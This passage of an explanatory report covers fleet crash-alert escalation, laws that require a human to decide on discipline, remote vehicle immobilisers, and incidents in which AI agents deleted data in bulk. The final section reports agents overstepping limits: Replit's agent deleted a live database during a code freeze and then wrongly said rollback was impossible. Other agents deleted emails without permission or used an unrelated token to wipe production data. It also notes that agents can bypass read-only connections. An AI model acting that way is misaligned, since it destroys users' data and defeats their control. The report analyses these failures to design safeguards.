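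| Netradyne | Coaching steps and collision records, by its own account | Sets the goals for coaching |
| Samsara | Some coaching feedback | Contacts emergency services from the dashboard |

### Who calls for an ambulance

Fleet-safety systems escalate suspected crashes faster than other alerts. Motive describes software that looks for sudden changes in acceleration and for vertical movement that indicates a rollover, then examines the camera footage. Motive's *Accident Management* reports that the company also employs more than 400 people to check the videos, and that they assess over 100 potential crashes for every real incident.

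Motive's *First Responder* sets out what happens when the reviewers find a life-threatening collision. They look for signs such as a badly damaged vehicle, an incapacitated driver or a person struck by the vehicle. They also treat uncertainty about the driver's condition after a rollover as life-threatening, so a driver whom nobody can see or reach still gets an alert. The rest of the process depends on the fleet's own staff:

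1. Motive alerts fleet managers and safety managers by email, text message or a notification on their phones.
2. A manager opens the alert, watches the video and can message the driver or start a live stream from the vehicle.
3. If the driver seems to need help, the manager asks for an emergency number. Motive supplies one that connects to the dispatch centre nearest the crash and works for ten minutes.
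4. The manager calls. The dispatcher automatically receives the driver's name, the vehicle's details, and the time and place of the crash.

A manager who misses the ten-minute window can generate another number within six hours of the crash. But Motive "will never call EMS [emergency medical services] on your behalf", and its instructions include no further step if no manager opens the alert. If the only safety manager is asleep at 3 a.m., the alert stays unopened. A fleet that runs at night therefore needs its own timeout rule, such as a phone call to a second manager after one minute and to a staffed control room after two.

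Emergency dispatchers may also have less information than a fleet expects. Motive describes its crash detection system as sending the vehicle's location to dispatch centres, but the help page links data sharing to the manager's call. Fleets should assume that no ambulance is coming until somebody has made that call.

Samsara also routes drivers' emergency alerts through a manager. A driver can press an SOS button in the company's app, which alerts administrators and shows them live camera footage, and a manager can then contact the emergency services from the dashboard. Samsara also makes a wearable device for people working outside the vehicle. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that one click connects the wearer directly to the emergency services, who get the person's location and can listen to what is happening. The device also detects falls and responds automatically. A customer should find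 out whether that response includes an emergency call, because a worker who jumps down from a trailer might trigger one.

Few people should be able to wipe devices, but it is dangerous if only one person can receive a crash alert, because that person might be ill or asleep. More people should be able to receive the alert and call for help than to watch old cab video, download it or start a disciplinary case.

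### When to escalate without waiting

Suppose a manager hasn't answered a crash alert and the software could pass it directly to an emergency dispatcher. Let *p* be the probability that the crash is real, *C* the cost of a false alarm, and *D* the harm from further delay if the crash is real. Escalating now has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*C*, because it wastes *C* only when the alert is false. Waiting has an expected cost of *pD*. Escalating is therefore better when

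*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C*/(*C* + *D*).

If delay does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, *D* = 9*C* and the threshold is 0.1. The software should escalate any alert with more than a one in ten chance of being real, even though most calls near that threshold will be false.

The same formula leads to the opposite conclusion for a wipe. Here *p* is the probability that the agent has picked the right device, *C* is the harm from erasing the wrong one, and *D* is the harm from leaving the right one intact for longer. If the agent has already locked the lost phone, *D* is fairly small. If *C* is nine times *D*, the agent should go ahead without an answer only when *p* exceeds 0.9. An organisation that requires approval has usually decided that it can't assume such accuracy, so an unanswered request should expire.

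For crashes, the threshold depends heavily on how much harm a delay causes. At a product launch covered by Work Truck, Motive's Nihar Gupta said that help takes an average of 19 minutes to reach a crash, and that deaths at serious collisions fall by 13% for every minute saved. If each minute had that effect, a five-minute delay would double the deaths. Motive sells faster crash response, so a fleet shouldn't base its thresholds on this figure, but *D* can clearly be very large when a driver is bleeding or trapped.

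The probability *p* that an alert is real, on the other hand, starts very low. Motive's reviewers see over 100 potential crashes for each real incident, so *p* is about 0.01 or less before review. Sending every unreviewed alert to dispatchers would make sense only if delaying a real alert did at least 99 times as much harm as a false alarm. Human review is worth the delay if it quickly removes most of the false alerts.

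An unanswered call to the driver can also change *p*. Suppose an alert has a 5% chance of being real, and the software calls the driver. If 80% of seriously injured drivers fail to answer but only 20% of unhurt ones do, an unanswered call raises the probability to about 17%, which is above the 10% threshold. If 70% of unhurt drivers also fail to answer, because they are driving or have left the cab, the probability rises only to about 6%. These percentages are invented, but a fleet could measure how often unhurt drivers fail to answer by calling drivers after false alerts.

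When a manager doesn't respond to an alert, help will probably take longer to arrive, which increases *D* and so lowers the threshold for escalation, even though the silence isn't evidence about the crash. An alert that was too doubtful to send to a dispatcher while a manager was watching may therefore be worth escalating once it is clear that nobody is watching.

The formula compares escalating now with waiting, but a quick check is often better than either. For an alert with *p* = 0.3, *C* = 1 and *D* = 9, calling a dispatcher immediately has an expected loss of 0.7. If a manager could settle the question with one minute of live video, and that delay caused a loss of 0.5 in a real crash, checking first would have an expected loss of 0.15 plus the manager's time. The check needs its own deadline, since its advantage disappears if the manager never opens the video.

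A volume limit would be dangerous if it held back crash alerts, although such limits are useful for device wipes. A pile-up in fog could involve several lorries from the same company, and each alert would be equally urgent. When an unusually high number of crash alerts arrives, the system should bring in more reviewers and warn the dispatch centre that some may be false.

### False emergency calls from the ski slopes

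Apple's Crash Detection, released in September 2022 on the iPhone 14 and new Apple Watches, escalates without a manager. If the device detects what seems to be a severe car crash and the user doesn't respond within 20 seconds, it calls the emergency services, according to *Apple responds to false crash detection report* (2023). Android Authority gives 10 seconds, which may refer only to the final part of the warning. Crash Detection uses ordinary sensor software, not an AI agent, so it is evidence about automatic escalation but not about how agents behave.

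The first false calls came from iPhones on a roller coaster at the Kings Island amusement park in Ohio. *WCPO* (2022) reports that the Warren County emergency centre received 12 of these calls between 18 September and 9 October 2022.

After the ski season began, dispatchers in Grand County, Colorado, were getting 20 to 30 automated calls a day from the slopes, according to The Colorado Sun. Pitkin County, also in Colorado, received 15 to 20 a day, and iMore's *iPhone 14 has another crash detection problem, this time it's skiing* reports that none had been a real emergency on the slopes. The sheriff in Cook County, Minnesota, counted 155 false calls from 1 December, according to Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls*. AppleInsider's *Apple seeks 911 dispatcher feedback over Emergency SOS skier misfires* reports up to 20 calls a day in Carbon County, Pennsylvania.

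Skiers often didn't notice the warning because they were wearing several layers of clothing, Android Authority explains. The timeout rule treats a missing response as a sign of injury, but on a ski slope it usually meant the skier had missed the warning. In a *New York Times* report reposted by Readwise, a dispatcher in Summit County called back a silent caller and reached a man who was skiing happily and whose watch had been calling the emergency number for three days.

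Officials disagreed about how much harm the false calls did. Summit County's director told reporters that they were "absolutely diverting essential resources" from people who needed them. iMore notes that dispatchers answer calls in order, so false calls delayed real ones. Grand County's sheriff called them "problematic and time-consuming" but said they hadn't affected dispatch operations. His staff could often tell that there was no emergency and didn't call back unless they had another sign of trouble. That saves time, but dispatchers who have learned to expect false alarms could leave an injured skier without help.

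Some of the calls are real. The week The Colorado Sun reported the problem, two iPhones alerted dispatchers at Vail at the same moment, and both owners had been in a car crash. An alert from a road is much more likely to be real than one from a ski run, so a system could use location to give a longer warning on the slopes without delaying calls from the road.

It's hard to show that Apple chose the wrong threshold. Even if Pitkin County received 500 of these calls in a month and none was real, the true rate of real emergencies could be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, calling is justified under the formula if delay does more than about 166 times as much harm as a false alarm. That ratio is plausible, since a false alarm may take a dispatcher two minutes and a missed emergency may result in a death. But *C*, the harm from each false alarm, rises with the number of calls. One extra call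 a day hardly matters, but thirty can keep someone with a heart attack waiting. Each phone places its call independently, and the dispatch centre has to handle them all.

Apple acknowledged that the feature had called emergency services when users hadn't had a severe crash or fall, and said that it had also helped save several lives. The company collected feedback from dispatchers and released updates in late 2022 meant to reduce false calls. Dispatchers were still complaining in early February 2023, so the updates hadn't solved the problem. Pitkin County's dispatch director said Apple had told him to expect a fix in the first quarter of that year.

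Ski resorts put up signs asking visitors to update their devices or turn off crash detection. Turning it off stops the false emergency calls, but a skier who forgets to turn it on again has no crash detection on the drive home. A fleet has the same problem if it silences alerts for a whole route because a rough quarry road triggers false ones.

### Missed crashes and wrong labels

Fleets rarely publish their detection errors, so most of the evidence comes from vendors. Motive warns that it cannot guarantee that it will detect every life-threatening collision, but its help page gives no rate of missed crashes. A severe crash could break the camera or cut its power, and a remote road might have no mobile signal. In Gupta's figures for Motive, 54% of fatal crashes involving large trucks happened in rural areas, where coverage is often poor. If a moving truck stops reporting, the software should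 alert someone to contact the driver, for the same reason that a staged rollout has to count laptops that don't report back.

Geotab claims that its detection is "accurate up to 99%" with "virtually zero false alerts". The accuracy figure comes from a 90-day pilot with one large American fleet, and Geotab doesn't publish the false-alarm rate with it. Even 99% accuracy can produce many false alerts when the behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 clips show a driver using a phone, and the software classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It flags 99 of the clips that show phone use and 99 of the 9,900 that don't, so half the messages about phone use go to drivers who weren't using a phone.

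When an alert leads to coaching, the driver can usually correct a mistaken label by disputing the clip. Lytx asks the driver to acknowledge the coaching session and the behaviour. If drivers must acknowledge the behaviour to clear the task, the fleet gains a record that looks like an admission, even where the camera system mislabelled a sandwich as a phone. The app should let drivers reject the label, and a person should review every rejection.

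A faulty update can also mislabel the behaviour of a whole fleet at once. If a company with 3,000 vehicles normally sends 60 coaching messages a day and one morning has 900 ready to send, the increase is probably due to a change in the camera's software rather than in how people are driving. Holding the batch until somebody checks a few clips does almost no harm, since none of these messages is urgent. The hold shouldn't apply to warnings in the cab or to suspected crashes.

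### Discipline as a separate action

Suspending or dismissing a driver because of an alert is a high-impact action that should have its own permission and approver. A wrongful dismissal can cost someone their income, while checking first usually takes a day or two, so the escalation formula sets a high threshold. The software can run coaching automatically without also having permission to add a warning to the driver's personnel file.

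The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires a human to make any decision that restricts, suspends or ends a worker's account or contract, or that does equivalent harm. Platforms must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. The people who oversee automated decisions need the training and authority to overrule them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

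The human-decision rule covers temporary suspensions as well as dismissals, so a ride-hailing platform can't automatically suspend a driver's account. If a camera flags a driver as dangerously drowsy at night, the platform could still warn the driver automatically, but it needs somebody on duty who can decide whether to suspend the account.

The directive may also restrict drowsiness cameras. It bars platforms from using automated monitoring to process data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, or to infer the worker's health. Its articles don't mention fatigue, so it is uncertain whether the ban covers detecting heavy eyelids. A platform needs legal advice before it uses these cameras, even if it never disciplines anyone.

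The directive covers people who work through digital labour platforms, including self-employed drivers. To count as a platform, a company must provide a service at a customer's request, at least partly online, organise individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service, and use automated monitoring or decision-making. A ride-hailing or food-delivery app clearly fits. A traditional haulage firm with employed drivers and dashboard cameras probably doesn't, although one that takes orders through an app could be a closer case. The EU's general data-protection law, which also applies to ordinary employers, restricts decisions made solely by automated means. The directive's right to reasons and review excludes workers who count as business users under another EU regulation, but its requirement for a human decision has no such exception.

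Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. In late November, Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as the three that had done so. Lithuania had joined them by the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November. The European Commission can take late countries to court, but in the meantime a driver's protection depends on where they work.

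California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2027. Under GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) text, an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the decision with the data behind it or other evidence, such as a personnel file or an interview. The employer can't use an output that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or that nobody can corroborate. The employer must also give the employee a written notice that includes a human contact.

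A driver safety score would probably count as an automated decision system, because the definition includes scores and classifications that help people make decisions with a material effect on someone. It is less clear when an employer relies on the score "primarily". The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* says that the law doesn't define the word and that courts will probably test it. An employer might argue that the score was only one of several factors. However, once a case establishes that the employer used such a system for discipline, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

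The Californian law covers private- and public-sector employees but not independent contractors. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) reports that legislators removed protections for gig workers before it passed. A self-employed ride-hailing driver is therefore covered by the human-decision rule in an EU country that has adopted the EU directive, but not in California. An employed lorry driver at an ordinary haulage firm is covered in California but probably not by the directive. Unionised drivers may lose the Californian protection if their collective agreement explicitly waives it and provides its own safeguards against algorithmic management.

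CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that an earlier draft of the California law would have let workers request a copy of their last 12 months of data, but the final law requires only a meaningful description of it. A driver accused of using a phone would therefore have no right under this law to see the clip, although a fair employer would show it. The penalty is $500 per violation, which is small for one driver but comes to $150,000 if an employer disciplines 300 drivers without human review.

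A second California law, AB 1883, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bars employers from using AI surveillance to infer people's emotional state. Unlike the EU directive, it makes an exception for tools that ensure safety, which may cover drowsiness cameras. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* describes the scope of that exception as unsettled. A fleet that uses the same camera to judge whether drivers seem irritable with customers would have a much weaker claim to the exception.

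Neither the EU directive nor the Californian act specifies how long the human reviewer must spend on a case. A manager who approves 200 suspensions in an afternoon might comply with the wording and still check very little, as people can with any approval they repeat too often. A fleet can make the review more meaningful by showing the manager the full clip before the software's label and asking the driver for an explanation before the manager decides. An AI agent can collect the clip and the driver's answer, but it shouldn't have permission to suspend the driver or close the review.

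## Disabling vehicles remotely

Some fleet systems can stop a vehicle from starting. Haulage firms install remote immobilisers mainly to prevent theft, and some car dealers use them on customers who fall behind with their payments. An operator can reverse the command in seconds, but that doesn't undo any harm the driver came to while the vehicle wouldn't start. Roles and approvers help less here than with wiping a device, because the danger depends on what the vehicle is doing when the command takes effect.

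### How an immobiliser works

Turning the key sends current through a wire to the starter motor, which starts the engine. An immobiliser adds a relay, an electrically controlled switch, that can break this connection. *Administration > Vehicles > Immobilizer*, from the vehicle-tracking company Frotcom, describes how a message to the tracking device opens the relay. Once the driver has switched the engine off, it won't start again until the device receives a second message.

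A running engine no longer needs its starter, so cutting the starter wire doesn't stop a moving vehicle. Samsara confirms this for its own immobiliser. Other designs cut the fuel or the ignition, and Navixy's *Implementing safe remote vehicle immobilization in rental fleets* warns that doing this while the vehicle is moving can cause a sudden loss of control. Teltonika, which makes vehicle trackers, offers a third design that gradually slows a moving vehicle to a stop on a remote command.

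Cutting only the starter is the safest of the three, but it can still do harm. If a driver stalls on a level crossing just after the relay opens, the engine won't restart. Frotcom warns that if an immobilised vehicle enters an area without mobile coverage, the operator can't release it remotely, and a technician may have to go to it. Being stranded in a remote area on a winter night could put the driver in danger.

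### More than 100 cars in Austin

In early 2010, customers of Texas Auto Center, a car dealership in Austin, began reporting that their cars wouldn't start or that their horns kept sounding. The dealership fitted its cars with immobilisers so that it could disable them when buyers missed payments. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reports that, according to police, a 20-year-old man the dealership had fired used a former colleague's password to disable starters and set off horns on more than 100 vehicles. Police charged him with breach of computer security. Computerworld's *Car-hacking* later called his legal status unclear, so the police account remains an accusation. The case did not involve an AI agent.

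The dealership had closed the man's own account when he left, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Disgruntled employee accused of remotely disabling over 100 cars*, which relayed a Wired report, but that would not have stopped him if he knew a colleague's password. The article also mentions a database of 1,100 customers, which suggests the colleague's account could access far more cars than the intruder disabled.

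In F&I and Showroom's *PayTeck's System Blocks Damage from Inside Invasion* (2010), James Krueger, president of the immobiliser's maker, Pay Technologies, said that some dealers let one person manage the system while others gave the login to hundreds of employees. He didn't say which Texas Auto Center had done. A shared login undermines role-based permissions, because the dealer can't revoke one person's access without changing the login for everybody.

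Several owners had to call tow trucks, and some missed work and lost pay. None of the reports mentions a crash, and Infosecurity Magazine notes that the system could not stop moving cars. That limit was built into the equipment, so it held even though the intruder had a valid password.

The dealership had warning signs but at first took them for separate problems. From mid-February, staff noticed changes to customer records, including one that listed the dead rapper Tupac Shakur as the buyer of a 2009 vehicle. When customers started calling, staff assumed the cars had mechanical faults. Then they discovered that someone had ordered $130,000 in parts and equipment from the immobiliser's maker. An alert comparing the number of disabled cars with the number of overdue loans would probably have revealed the sabotage sooner.

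The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010) reported that the trouble ended only after the dealership reset its passwords, but Pay Technologies claimed that it changed all the passwords itself and then gave the dealership steps for reversing the commands. Records of each command also mattered, because releasing every car would have released those the dealership had disabled for missed payments. Investigators used the system's logs to trace the commands to the man's computer.

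### The MiCODUS tracker

The intruder in Austin needed a password, but a badly designed tracker can let someone in without one issued by the owner. On 19 July 2022, CISA (2022) warned of six weaknesses in the MV720, a vehicle tracker from the Chinese company MiCODUS that can also cut off fuel. Malwarebytes' *Vulnerabilities in GPS tracker could have “life-threatening” implications* (2022) put the number in use at 1.5 million, across 420,000 customers, including military and law enforcement agencies.

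An intruder could have taken control of any MV720, according to CISA's *MiCODUS MV720 GPS tracker (Update A)* (2022). They could then have seen the vehicle's location and past routes, cut off its fuel, and disarmed its alarms. CISA rated the most serious weaknesses 9.8 out of 10 for severity but knew of no public attack method aimed specifically at them.

MiCODUS had released no fix by 18 July, the day before CISA's warning, according to Industrial Cyber's *Severe vulnerabilities in vehicle GPS trackers affect critical infrastructure sector, BitSight discloses*. In the 20 September update to its advisory, *ICSA-22-200-01* (2022), CISA wrote that MiCODUS had "reportedly fixed" the weaknesses with an update to its web platform and new versions of its Android and iPhone apps. It is unclear from CISA's wording whether anyone outside the company had checked the fixes. CISA listed no update to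 the software on the tracker itself, so a cautious owner would ask MiCODUS whether the tracker needs one.

Even perfectly assigned roles could have left a fleet exposed, since an intruder who bypasses the login also bypasses the roles. A rule inside the vehicle that blocked commands to cut the fuel above walking pace could still have prevented the worst outcome, provided the intruder couldn't change it.

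### Safeguards in current products

To disable a vehicle in Samsara's dashboard, a user needs a separate permission called Immobilization Manager, as well as permission to edit gateways, the in-vehicle units that receive the command. A dispatcher who can see a lorry on the map therefore can't necessarily disable it. Customers can also limit a role to vehicles with a particular tag, so that a manager in Leeds, for example, can't disable lorries in Bristol.

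The dashboard requires the user to confirm before it sends the command, and Frotcom also requires a code. These steps mainly guard against careless clicks. Samsara's instructions don't mention a second approver.

Samsara also explains that its immobiliser engages only below a threshold speed, by default 6 mph (10 km/h), and that a command sent to a faster vehicle waits until it slows down. A customer can raise the threshold to 50 mph. According to Motive's *How to Enable Vehicle Immobilization Using Mobile Phone Browser*, Motive's command instead takes effect when the engine shuts off, and the vehicle's page shows "Pending Immobilization" until then.

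Samsara's immobiliser can also act without anyone sending a command. A customer can configure it to engage when someone tampers with the equipment or when GPS jamming lasts for a set time, ten minutes by default. These settings apply to every vehicle in the organisation unless the customer lists exceptions. One jammer left running at a lorry park could therefore immobilise dozens of vehicles from the same fleet.

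To limit the harm from such false alarms, the customer can have vehicles released automatically after a delay, 45 minutes by default. This would also release a stolen lorry if the thief waited. Without automatic release, the vehicle stays disabled until a dispatcher or an outside program releases it.

Frotcom can automatically immobilise vehicles outside permitted working hours. This is riskier for drivers, because someone who is running late and stops for fuel after the shift officially ends might not be able to leave.

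Samsara has a fleet-wide Immobilization Report for later checks, and its dashboard shows whether relays have responded to commands. A fleet should send these records to storage that the people who can immobilise vehicles can't edit.

Geotab's *Installation Guide* makes outside partners and installers responsible for designing a system that blocks the starter. Its *IOX-OUTPUTM*, which describes a part for controlling a relay remotely, warns against using the part in safety-critical applications. Two fleets with the same Geotab software could therefore have very different protection, depending on who wired the vehicles.

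### Can an AI agent send the command?

An outside application can disable a vehicle remotely. Samsara has a beta API that changes the state of a vehicle's immobiliser, and the application needs an API token with the "Write Vehicle Immobilization" permission to use it. Navixy's *Engine immobilizer* documents a similar command. An organisation could connect either one to its own AI agent.

Samsara accepts up to 100 of these requests a minute, each for one vehicle. In about a minute, a faulty program could disable as many vehicles as the Austin intruder reportedly did in total. It could disable a fleet of 5,000 in 50 minutes. The rate limit therefore does little to contain a mistake, and an organisation that lets software send this command should add a much lower cap of its own, as with wipes.

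The ready-made connections for AI agents are more restricted. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking language models to outside tools. Samsara's *MCP* describes a read-only connection limited by the user's role and tags, so an agent can list lorries that are low on fuel but can't disable them.

Geotab's connection can make changes, such as creating zones and sending messages to drivers, with the signed-in user's permissions, but it blocks deleting vehicles and users. Anthropic's *MyGeotab MCP* lists the connection's tools, and none is specifically for immobilising a vehicle. An agent may still be able to do so indirectly, because Geotab's relay can respond to conditions that a customer defines in Geotab's software, and the connection lets an agent set up rules there. A fleet with such a relay should test whether an agent can change the rule that triggers it.

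Teslemetry, an independent service, gives AI agents access to every vehicle command in Tesla's fleet interface, but it is unclear whether any of those commands immobilises a car. No known documentation describes a ready-made AI connection with a dedicated immobilise command.

A read-only connection also restricts only what passes through it. In *Meraki MCP Server*, Cisco warns that an agent for network equipment with a read-write key might bypass the read-only connection and call the main interface directly. An agent that only answers questions about a fleet should therefore never have access to a token that can immobilise vehicles, even one that a developer left in a configuration file for another purpose.

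### What a condition on the vehicle adds

An administrator may assign a role months before anyone uses it, and an approver decides some minutes before the command takes effect, but a parked vehicle can start moving in seconds. Suppose a manager sees that a lorry is parked in a depot and approves a request to disable it, but the lorry's gateway is offline. Samsara queues the command until the gateway reconnects, by which time the driver may be on a main road. The manager's decision was reasonable when made, but only a check at the moment of execution can detect whether the lorry has since started moving.

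The device in the vehicle should do that check, because a server has only the last speed it received, and a lorry at 50 mph covers about 670 metres in 30 seconds. The device also needs a rule for missing data. If someone jams the GPS signal, the device can't measure speed by satellite, so it should get the speed from the vehicle itself or not disable the starter.

Each control catches different mistakes:

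| Command | Role and scope | Second approver | Speed condition in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the right lorry while it is on a motorway | Allow it | May not know it is moving | Delays it until the lorry slows |
| Disable the wrong lorry in a depot | Allow it if the lorry is in scope | May notice the mistake | Allows it |
| Disable 100 parked cars with a stolen password | Allow it if the account covers them | Should notice the number | Allows it |
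| Disable a lorry that has stopped on a level crossing | Allow it | May notice the location | Allows it |

"Only when stationary" is too weak a rule because a lorry below 6 mph could be on a level crossing or in a motorway queue. A stricter rule could require that the engine has been off for five minutes, that the vehicle is in a depot or lorry park, and that it has a mobile signal so the operator can release it. A thief could defeat this rule by never parking in a depot or lorry park. For a confirmed theft, the fleet might therefore relax the location requirement if a person is watching the vehicle live.

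Whoever can send the command to disable a vehicle shouldn't also be able to change the conditions under which it works. If an agent's role lets it edit Samsara's settings, the agent could raise the speed threshold to 50 mph and then send the command. A limit built into the wiring is harder to get around, because a relay on the starter wire can't stop a running engine, whatever permissions an account has.

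In Austin, a speed condition would not have protected the cars parked outside their owners' homes. Requiring a valid reason for the command, such as the buyer being behind on payments, might have helped. But someone was also altering the dealership's customer records at the time, and an intruder who can edit payment records can make any buyer look overdue. The information used to check a condition has to come from a system that the sender of the command can't change.

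Organisations could apply the same idea to wipes by allowing them only on devices that a separate inventory lists as lost or retired. Most of the laptops that the attacker erased at Stryker were presumably in everyday use, so this check would have blocked those wipes unless the attacker had also changed the inventory.

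## AI agents that deleted data in bulk

Between July 2025 and September 2026, AI agents deleted databases, emails and files while working for users who had asked for something else. These are cases of overreach, in which an agent's action goes beyond what its user asked for or allowed, whereas the Stryker attacker and the intruder in Austin set out to do damage. The agents were working on software and email, not on fleets of devices, but the safeguards that failed were roles, approvals and instructions of the kind a device-management team would also use.

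### Instructions that nothing enforced

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with Replit's AI agent. Replit's users describe the program they want in plain language, and the agent writes and runs the code. The agent deleted the app's live database during a code freeze Lemkin had declared, a period in which nobody may change the system. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

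The agent could reach this data because Replit apps then used a single database for development and live use, although SaaStr's team had assumed there were two. Lemkin had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but these were only text in the conversation, and nothing on the platform blocked a change.

Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then wrongly told Lemkin he couldn't roll back the database, and that he later recovered the data himself. SaaStr explains that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. The Stack (2025) was less sympathetic to Lemkin and quoted documentation describing a rollback that covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim. An organisation should have its own recovery instructions rather than rely on the agent that caused the loss.

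Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced separate databases for development and live use, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses another. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that a planning mode still wouldn't enforce a code freeze.

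Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, also relied on an instruction. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* describes how the agent moved hundreds of emails to the trash or the archive without showing her a plan. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to its host computer to shut it down.

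Yue blamed the size of her inbox. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw replaces older parts of a long session with a summary, a step known as compaction. Yue believed the summary had left out her instruction. She had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as also wondering whether she had missed one.

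When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and that it had violated the rule. Her question had just repeated the rule, so although the reply seems to contradict her explanation, it doesn't show whether the instruction was still in the model's context when the deletions began.

The agent wrote the rule into a memory file, which would survive compaction, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. The file makes the rule harder to lose but doesn't enforce it. Other users told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but she had worded her two orders differently. Such a command is of little use to someone who doesn't know the exact word. The reports don't mention any change to OpenClaw itself or whether Yue recovered the emails. She may well have, since email services usually keep trashed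 messages for some time.

### A token meant for web addresses

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, had a coding agent working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how the agent ran into a problem with login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.

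The agent found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but the token also allowed the agent to delete storage. The agent sent one request, which deleted the live database and its backups in the same volume within nine seconds.

Afterwards the agent quoted one of its instructions, which was never to run destructive "git commands" unless the user explicitly asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command, so the deletion went against the rule's intent but not its wording. Crane had also put safety rules in the project's settings, and he considered both sets of rules violated.

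The next morning, customers arrived at car-rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. On Monday 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce its safety rules, but he considered Railway's failures arguably worse. Its API had not asked for confirmation, and he wrote that every token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replying that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment within a project. PocketOS's token had the widest access available, though he conceded that Railway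 hadn't made the choice obvious.

Abdelwahab is right that narrower tokens existed, but they might not have helped. As he describes them, these tokens are limited in where they work but not in what they can do there. Only Railway's sign-in for outside apps offers more detailed permissions. If PocketOS needed to change web addresses for its live service, a token limited to the live environment could still have deleted the live database. Crane overstated the problem, but he did need a token that could only change web addresses.

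Railway already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, but deletions through its API took effect immediately. It has since extended the 48-hour period to the API and delayed the deletion of backups. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's ready-made connection for AI agents, which uses short-lived credentials and a fixed set of tools, and claims that an agent therefore can't "go rogue". That claim is too strong, because an agent can bypass the connection. PocketOS's agent called the main API directly with a token it found on the computer. Cisco warns about the same kind of bypass for network equipment.

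### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a live system. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, relayed a Financial Times report that the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. The Financial Times cited people familiar with the matter.

Amazon said a misconfigured role, not AI, caused the interruption, which it described as extremely limited. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted Amazon about it. The Decoder reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that they made mistakes more common.

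Amazon didn't deny in its reply that Kiro deleted the environment, so the two accounts differ mainly over the cause. According to the Financial Times text reposted as *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. The engineers also didn't need the second person's approval that they would normally need. Amazon answered that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

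Amazon is right that the role was too broad, since a person with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment. But an engineer working by hand might not have chosen to. An agent that inherits a careful employee's excessive permissions may use them on its first day, even if the employee had gone years without using them.

In response, Amazon required peer review for access to live systems, among other measures. None of these accounts reports a loss of customer data, so the case is better evidence about destructive commands than about data loss. The Financial Times reported a second incident, but Amazon called the claim that it affected Amazon Web Services "entirely false".

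### When deleting files is part of the task

Some agents need permission to delete because the user has asked them to tidy up. In August 2026 the developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted a script to remove the temporary files his AI agents left behind. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Claude tested whether the script would recognise his home directory, the folder containing his own files, as dangerous to delete. The script did, but the test's clean-up step reused the variable that held the home directory's location, and so deleted the directory.

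Guillemot lost 700 GB of files, including a week's work, and rebuilt most of it from version-control records, session logs and other sources. Anthropic's software had automatically switched to a less capable model before the test. Tom's Hardware suspects that this contributed to the error, but a stronger model might have made the same mistake.

The evidence for a similar case from September is a single Reddit post that has since disappeared. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer told a coding agent to work on copies and leave the live files alone. The test folder contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other locations. While clearing the test folder, the agent followed them and deleted 48,218 live files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the stored file versions that Git needed to restore them. If the account is accurate, the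 agent broke a clear instruction because it misread what it was deleting.

### Which controls would have stopped the deletions

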